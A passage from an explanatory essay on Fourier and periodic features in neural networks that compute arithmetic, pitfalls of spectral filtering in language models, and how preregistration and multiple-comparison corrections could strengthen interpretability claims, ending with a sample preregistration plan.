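cos = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or three o'clock, and 8 + 7 = 15 is indeed 3 modulo 12.

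The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is correct. A single wave with one cycle over the 113 numbers would barely separate neighbouring answers, because an answer off by one would score 0.998. If the five frequencies have equal weight, their scores sum to 5 for the correct answer and about −2 for an answer off by one.

The proposal makes predictions about the inside of the network. In the cosine identity, for example, the two products must have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, whereas a network that merely contained the five frequencies could have any coefficients. For the 14-cycle wave, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 and −43.6. Across the ten cosine and sine components, the predicted formula explained 93–98% of the variance.

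They also removed frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five increased the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. This gain is tiny because the loss was already almost zero (2.4 × 10⁻⁷), but it shows that the network did not need the other frequencies. Deleting the ten corresponding directions from the MLP activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for random guessing.

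*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions later work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, so a few sharp spectral peaks are not enough to identify an algorithm.

### The right order for multiplication

Networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 seemed to need every frequency. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) traced this to the order in which the numbers were listed. The successive powers of 3 modulo 113 (1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, ...) include every number from 1 to 112. Multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list, because multiplying powers of 3 adds their exponents.

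In ordinary order, the number vectors had a nearly flat spectrum. In the new order, the spectrum had four sharp peaks, and 97% of the MLP neurons had more than 85% of their power at a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order.

The task determines the order in advance. This matters because trying many orders until one gave peaks would be likely to turn up patterns in noise. Other numbers can replace 3 as the base, but that only relabels the frequencies. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network uses these four frequencies is weaker than for addition.

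### Numbers in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260. They converted the output of each attention and MLP block into scores for the possible answers and computed the spectrum of those scores. The spectrum had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as well as slow components, which appeared mainly in the MLPs. They proposed that the slow components estimate the size of the answer, while the fast ones determine details such as its last digit.

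To test this, they changed each block's output as little as possible while removing either the slow or the fast components. Accuracy without any filter was 99.7%.

| Components removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (periods above 10.4) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast (periods up to 10.4) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The accuracies alone are hard to interpret because the two filters removed different numbers of frequencies, and the comparison does not control for how much variance each removed. The errors are stronger evidence. Without slow components in the MLPs, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Without fast components in attention, they were off by less than 6. General damage would be unlikely to produce both patterns.

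A GPT-2-XL that learned addition from scratch had no such peaks, and its answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached 54% accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100% when given frozen embeddings from the pretrained model. The pretrained embeddings therefore contain something useful for addition, but it may not be the periodic part, because they also represent the size of numbers.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. They modelled the vector for a number *a* as a combination of nine functions: *a* itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the resulting shape a helix because it circles while moving along a line.

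They then gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the right number's actual vector. The corresponding figures were 6.1 for nine principal components and 3.1 for a ninth-degree polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect, so having nine adjustable functions does not explain the real helix's success.

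In GPT-J, the spectrum was a less reliable guide to the mechanism than intervention. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a prominent peak at period 2 when they analyzed 360 numbers, but not when they analyzed 361. With an odd number of samples, the spectrum has no frequency bin at exactly half a cycle per number, so the wave's power leaks into nearby bins. They kept period 2 because interventions showed that it affected the model's answers.

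Nine principal components worked better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices, so it is still a hypothesis that these models use trigonometric identities.

The importance of periodic patterns also varies between models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found directions in which swapping activations between two problems also swaps the answers, then ranked them by how closely they aligned with the periodic patterns. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 most aligned of 16 directions produced 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, the 11 most aligned of 22 produced only 23%, even though its activations also have periodic structure.

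*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that periodic directions learned from addition in Llama also overlapped with causally important directions in tasks about cyclic concepts. An overlap at period 100 appeared only for addition, which was the only task with answers above 100.

### Peaks that a model cannot use

Peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 are too common to reveal much about a particular model. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found them in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in counts of how often each number appears in the training text. People write round numbers more often than others, so a vector that encoded only how common a number is would have similar peaks. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used random pieces of words as a baseline and found that their power was also concentrated at a few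 frequencies, though much less than it was for numbers.

Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's parity or last digit from its vector. They scored the probe on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Source of the number vectors | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Parity | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
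| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Counts of each number in the text | Yes | Chance | Chance |

A spectrum is computed from the vectors of all 1,000 numbers, so it can show a clear peak for a pattern that is hard to detect in the single number's vector that a model has to use. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. Over 1,000 numbers, the peak at period 2 is about 41 times the background, but the sign of that coordinate gives a number's parity correctly only 58% of the time.

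In general, how well a direction v in the vector space separates the groups depends on the ratio

(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

where S_B describes the variation between the groups' averages and S_W the variation within groups. For last digits, the power at period 10 and its harmonics determines the total variation between groups, but not how much numbers with the same last digit vary. The LSTM had more of this power than the transformer, yet its best ratio was about 100 times smaller.

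Fu and colleagues also changed the training text. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the transformer's probe scores fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between documents but kept their order, the last-digit score fell from 85 to 29. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but the transformer needs context to learn a code that probes can read.

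Changing the number base gave a more precise test. Models trained on addition in base 10 had perfect probe scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 had perfect scores for 3, 5 and 15. This links the periods to the task, but showing that a model uses the remainders a probe can decode still requires an intervention.

### Testing a rhythm across tokens

No published test appears to have provided comparable evidence for a rhythm across tokens in a language model. The arithmetic studies suggest what it would need:

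| Requirement | In arithmetic | For a rhythm across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| An axis with a natural order | Numerical value | Position in the text |
| A prediction of exact frequencies | Periods that depend on the number base | A period that depends on a stated feature of the text or task |
| An intervention specific to a frequency | Removing one of the five waves | Removing one narrow band |
| A control intervention of equal size | A fit with the same number of components | Removing another band with equal variance |

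Suppose a researcher claims that a ten-token rhythm helps a model predict line breaks in a poem with ten-token lines. If the claim is true, filtering out frequencies between 0.09 and 0.11 cycles per token from the model's activations should make it worse at predicting line breaks, with little effect on other tokens.

The control band has to contain as much variance as the rhythm's band. If the background falls as 1/f and the rhythm doubles the variance in its band, a control band that starts at 0.12 would have to extend to about 0.18, which would also avoid the rhythm's harmonic at 0.2. Without such a control, a larger effect from removing the rhythm's band might only mean that the researcher removed more variance, just as the effect of disabling synergistic heads might only reflect their depth.

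Shifting the rhythm would be an even better test. If the model uses the rhythm to time line breaks, delaying it by three tokens should make the model predict them three tokens late, which general damage to the model would not do.

The nearest existing test is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studied how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line. Removing the subspace that represents this count had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. As a control, the study removed a random subspace of the same dimension. Editing the count in six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. The study combines a matched control with a specific prediction about behaviour, although it concerns a count rather than an oscillation.

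### How filtering can mislead

*Language Through a Prism* (2020) filtered the activations of BERT's neurons across tokens to separate information at different scales. The filter can combine earlier and later tokens safely because BERT reads text in both directions. In a model that predicts the next token, the same filter can reveal the token it is supposed to predict.

A standard filter mixes information from later tokens into earlier activations because it is symmetric. It combines each activation with its neighbours, using a weight κ(τ) for the neighbour at an offset of τ tokens, where κ(−τ) = κ(τ). A filter that removes frequencies of 0.09 to 0.11 cycles per token draws on about 50 tokens on either side, including the one the model is supposed to predict next. The causal mask stops attention from using later tokens, but it cannot remove information that the filter has already mixed in.

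*FourierQK* (Zeris, 2026) suggests how large this effect can be when the filter is present during training. A small transformer that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time had a loss of 1.47 without filters. Symmetric filters on its queries and keys reduced the loss to as little as 0.31, while filters that used only past characters gave no improvement. One symmetric design reached 0.018, which Zeris attributes to leakage.

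Zeris's test on shuffled text does not rule out leakage. Zeris considers the 0.31 genuine because the model did much worse on that text, but a model that combined leaked information with ordinary spelling patterns would also do worse. A follow-up with the same main title, *FourierQK* (2026), acknowledges that all such two-sided filters make each position depend on future ones.

*The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) warns that leakage from later tokens is easy to miss because it improves the scores researchers use to choose models. Researchers can check for leakage directly by changing the text after some token and confirming that all the model's outputs up to that token stay exactly the same.

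A pretrained model with fixed weights has not learned to use the leak, but the leaked information can still raise or lower the score of the next token. A one-sided filter avoids the leak, but it delays the wave and takes roughly 50 tokens to respond to a band this narrow. One can also find the directions in activation space that carry the rhythm and remove them at each token separately. This cannot leak information between tokens, but it also removes everything else the model represents along those directions.

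Filtering can also push activations outside their usual range. In the earlier example, a unit is constant except at one token, where it is 16 standard deviations above its mean. Removing the frequency band from 0.09 to 0.11 creates ripples around the spike that are still about 0.6 standard deviations high ten tokens away. This unfamiliar input alone could disrupt later layers.

Random interventions can measure this kind of damage if they are large enough. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pushed activations the same distance in random directions as in the direction under test. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which studied modular arithmetic, compared its ablations with ablations of random subspaces of equal rank.

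Subspaces of equal rank can contain different amounts of variance. A random 22-dimensional subspace of Gemma 4 12B's 3,840-dimensional residual stream contains on average only 0.6% of the variance, so removing it would usually do little. Juan and colleagues instead drew their random subspaces from the principal components that the activations occupy, which makes the comparison fairer.

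## What would preregistration add?

Surrogate data and random networks test one analysis at a time. A researcher looking for synchrony in a language model can choose among many analyses, and choosing after seeing the results can produce a false positive even if each test is sound. Preregistration removes much of this freedom because the researcher publishes a dated statement of the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing the data.

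### Sixty tests

Suppose a researcher considers five frequency bands, four sets of layers and three measures of synchrony, which makes 60 possible tests. If there is no synchrony and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

and the average number of false positives is three. Real tests overlap because they use the same activations. If the 60 were worth only ten independent tests, the chance would still be 40%. Small decisions also multiply the options. Whether to drop the first token and whether to subtract a fitted line would turn 60 analyses into 240.

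A researcher can have this problem even after running a single test, if they chose the band and layers to test because those looked most promising in the plots.

A single analysis decision can change the result completely. Dropping the band-pass filter raised the coherence Sato measured from noise level to nearly 1. Sato reported both results, but a reader who saw only the second would have had no reason to suspect the first existed.

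### What corrections can and cannot fix

Family-wise correction limits the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. The simplest version, Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 60 tests would need p ≤ 0.05/60, or about 0.00083. It is valid however much the tests overlap, but when the tests overlap a lot, it misses more real effects than necessary. Alternatively, researchers can compute all 60 results for each surrogate dataset, put them on a common scale and keep the largest from each dataset. A result from the real data then has to exceed at least 95% of these maxima.

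False discovery rate correction accepts some false positives but limits their average share among the significant results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

p(k) ≤ 0.05 k/m

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts the k smallest p-values, where k is the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit. Suppose the five smallest of 60 p-values are 0.0004, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the limits for the first five ranks are 0.0008, 0.0017, 0.0025, 0.0033 and 0.0042, so the procedure accepts four results. Bonferroni correction accepts only one.

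Both methods require the number of tests the researcher tried. Suppose the researcher runs all 60, publishes only the 20 that use the most successful measure, and applies Bonferroni correction for 20. The chance of a false positive is then about 14% instead of 5%, if the tests are independent. Publishing only the best of the 60, with no correction, raises it back to 95%.

### Many teams, one dataset

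*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) measured how much analytic choices matter. Seventy teams received the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team used its usual methods to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams chose the same workflow.

For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. The figure was 6% for three others and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. Each hypothesis had support from at least four teams, so a researcher hoping for a positive result could have found a defensible analysis that gave one.

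The teams' statistical maps agreed better than their conclusions, and combining the maps revealed consistent activity. But when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and region definitions to every map, the results still varied about as much. The strongest predictor of a positive result was the smoothness of a team's map. The smoothing that teams deliberately applied did not fully explain this, so other processing steps probably contributed.

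Researchers also greatly overestimated how many teams would report significant results. In a betting market, people outside the teams predicted that 69% of teams would report a significant result, averaged across the hypotheses. Team members predicted 60%, even though they had analyzed the data themselves. The actual average was below a third.

Analyses of electrical recordings, which are closer to network activations, had similar problems. The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers* describes a March 2026 hackathon that used recordings from three brain areas in 18 mice. One question was which area had the most sharp-wave ripples (short bursts of fast oscillation). Of 17 teams, 12 found no difference, but some of those 12 found almost no ripples anywhere, while others found up to ten a minute in every area. Many teams used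 a band-pass filter and a threshold, with varying settings.

The teams split almost evenly among the answers when asked which pair of areas had the strongest directed connectivity. They agreed much more on a question about decoding, where classification accuracy is a well-defined number. The organisers deliberately left the questions vague, so some of the disagreement was about what the terms meant. A claim that attention heads "synchronise" is just as vague until someone specifies a frequency band and a measure.

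*EEGManyPipelines*, by Cesnaite and Busch, summarizes results from 168 teams that analyzed the same EEG dataset. The choice of high-pass filter, which removes slow components, affected the size of the effects. Whether a team found a significant effect was associated with the length of its baseline window, whether it averaged over time, and how it handled multiple comparisons. The correction for multiple comparisons therefore also needs to be fixed in advance.

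Agreement can also be high. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compared 38 analyses of brain activity measured with near-infrared light, and at least 80% of groups agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses. *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalyzed data from 100 social science papers. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but the average effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49 standard deviations. Published analyses may therefore exaggerate an effect's size even when its direction is right.

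### Does preregistration reduce positive results?

The strictest form of preregistration is the Registered Report. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that a journal reviews the plan before data collection and, if it accepts the plan, guarantees publication whatever the results. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the standard papers. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports reduce false positives, publication bias or both, but the comparison cannot separate these causes. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses, which could explain some of the difference.

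Parapsychology is a useful test of preregistration because most scientists believe its effects don't exist, and if they don't, only about 5% of tests should be significant. *Registered reports* examined early examples from this field. In registered papers, 8.4% of tests were significant (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% in unregistered papers.

The evidence for preregistration without the journal's guarantee is weaker. In the most closely matched comparison, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. They did have larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, so an equal share of positive results could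 still include fewer false ones. But the study provides no direct evidence of that.

The effect may also be weak because researchers often write incomplete plans or depart from them. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 50 articles with preregistered studies. Of these, 42 departed from the plan at least once, and 17 of those 42 disclosed none of their departures. More than 90% of the plans specified the hypotheses and the statistical model, but fewer than half covered data cleaning and fewer than 10% covered correction for multiple tests. A plan for analyzing network activations that omitted the equivalent steps could leave open the choice of filter, the handling of the first token and the number of bands.

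### Two failed predictions about transformers

Preregistered studies of neural network internals are rare. One public example from 2026 tested whether a transformer's residual stream contains a feature if and only if the model needs that feature to predict the next token. The researcher trained small transformers, with 0.27 to 13 million parameters, on seven domains: Othello games, Bach's music, city street routes, aircraft flights, permutation sequences, mazes and logs from a NASA web server.

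The researcher's controls included training on data with tokens shuffled within each sequence or across the whole dataset, and comparing probes on trained and untrained networks. These checks already weakened one apparent success. Swapping in activations from another city route strongly changed the model's predictions, but about 0.74 of the 0.94 improvement was present in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

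The first five domains were exploratory. For mazes, the researcher committed a prediction to a public repository on 27 May 2026, before generating the data. Choosing the next step requires the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell, so information about the starting cell should be nearly absent from the network's activations late in the path. The researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The prediction failed because the probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a difference of 0.15.

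The researcher then added a second mechanism to the rule, called carry-through, in which attention copies information forward from distinctive positions whether or not the model needs it. In a new commit on 31 May, the researcher predicted that, for the server logs, later activations would contain the size category of the first request but not a running count of large responses. The first prediction succeeded, with an advantage of 0.17 over the untrained network. The second failed because the count was also present, with an advantage of 0.29, or 0.22 after controlling for position in the session.

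If the threshold of 0.10 had not been fixed in advance, the researcher could easily have described these advantages as small and the rule as broadly correct. Instead, the researcher abandoned the claim that usefulness for prediction determines what the model stores. The write-up credits carry-through with two successful advance predictions, but the maze result inspired the idea, so only the server logs provided a test of it.

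A preregistered threshold can also be too easy to pass. Another project searched about 396,000 directions in a language model's weights for neurons associated with 13 programming idioms and passed its preset test for all 13. But the test compared the best of these directions with only 500 random ones. When the random search covered as many directions as the real one, the model's neurons did about as well as random directions. The project's plans are available only on request, so outsiders can't easily check what it fixed beforehand.

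No journal or conference appears to offer Registered Reports specifically for interpretability, although the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. The Open Science Framework, a repository that psychologists commonly use, also accepts plans from other fields. Brodeur and colleagues warn that its ordinary project files remain editable, so researchers need to register a frozen copy. A commit date in a code repository is weaker evidence of when a plan was written, because the person making the commit can set the date.

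### The case against

Preregistration only needs to cover the test that follows exploration. This addresses a worry some researchers may have, that it would discourage exploration, which is where most hypotheses come from. Nobody could have specified the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' addition network before looking at it, because they vary between training runs. But after studying one network, a researcher could predict that a new one would also use a few frequencies, with the coefficients that the trigonometric identities require. Registered Reports also let authors add exploratory analyses after the planned ones.

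A stronger objection is that anyone can run a language model on new text in minutes, whereas neuroscientists may need years to repeat an experiment. Running an unchanged script once on fresh text gives much of the protection of preregistration with less paperwork. However, it is also easy to keep trying new texts until a test succeeds. At a 5% significance threshold, a researcher who tries up to five times has a 23% chance of a false positive. Publishing the script and the number of runs in advance would prevent this.

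Preregistration also relies on trust. The weights of many models are public, so a researcher can run the whole analysis privately and then register a plan that matches the result. Readers cannot tell from the registration's timestamp whether the analysis came first.

The best response to all three objections is to explore freely on some data and reserve other data for the confirmatory test. Ideally, the reserved data does not exist when the researcher registers the plan. The texts can come from a program whose random seed is drawn publicly later, and the networks can be ones that nobody has trained or released yet.

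How far a result generalises depends on what the researcher holds out. Researchers can use new prompts to test whether an effect holds for other texts in the same model, and new training seeds to test whether it depends on one training run. To support a claim about language models in general, they need new models, and thousands of extra prompts from one model would not provide the same evidence. With five held-out models, if the direction of the effect were random in each, it would match the prediction in all five with probability 1/32, or about 3%.

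### A plan for one claim

Suppose exploratory work on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that attention heads synchronise more during reasoning. A short preregistration could read as follows:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Heads synchronise more when a model reads a logic puzzle to solve it than when it reads the same puzzle to check the spelling |
| Models | The first five open-weight models from different developers, with 7 to 10 billion parameters, that come out after registration and pass the task check |
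| Matched text | 400 new puzzles of 316 tokens per model, generated from a public random seed drawn after registration, with punctuation at the same irregularly spaced positions in every puzzle |
| Conditions | The same puzzle after two instructions of equal token length, one giving the question to solve and the other asking for a spelling check |
| Task check | When asked for the solution immediately after the puzzle, the model is at least 20 percentage points more accurate in the reasoning condition |
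| Axis and series | Token position within the puzzle, with one series per head giving the norm of its output |
| Band | 0.05–0.15 cycles per token, discarding 30 tokens at each end after filtering and computing the phase |
| Measure | Length of the average phase-difference arrow over the remaining 256 tokens, averaged over all pairs of heads |
| Surrogate | The same measure with the two heads' series taken from different puzzles in the same condition, averaged over 100 random pairings and subtracted |
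| Main result | D, the corrected synchrony for reasoning minus that for spelling, averaged over the puzzles |
| Untrained baseline | D for 100 copies of each model with random weights of matching size, given the same tokens |
| Smallest effect of interest | D = 0.02 |
| Success | In at least four models, the 95% confidence interval for D is entirely above 0.02 and D is higher than in all 100 random copies |
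| Failure | In at least two models, the 95% confidence interval is entirely below 0.02 |
| Any other result | Inconclusive |

The band is the one Ugail and Howard used for GPT-2-medium, so the researcher has not tuned it to the new data. The measure compares pairs of heads because the order parameter R can miss heads that are locked in opposite phases. The surrogates keep the smoothness of each head's series and its usual response to punctuation, both of which could change with the instruction.

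The smallest effect of interest, 0.02, is a judgement, and readers may prefer another value. It is about an eighth of the 0.16 that two unrelated noise series typically give in this band over 256 tokens. The number of puzzles should be based on how much D varies in the exploratory data. If D had a standard deviation of 0.08 between puzzles, then 400 puzzles would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.008. If there were no real difference, the interval would almost always be entirely below 0.02. An interval below 0.02 would be evidence against the claim, but a non-significant result alone would not.

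The researcher can still try the other bands, layer sets and measures and publish all the results as exploratory. Readers should know if the planned result disappears when the band moves slightly. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend analyzing complex data in several ways for this reason.

The plan should include the complete code, because a table can't specify every detail of a filter or a random initialisation. Testing the code on Llama-3.1-8B and on simulated series before registration would catch many of the errors that force changes later. If a change is still necessary, the researcher should report results from both versions.
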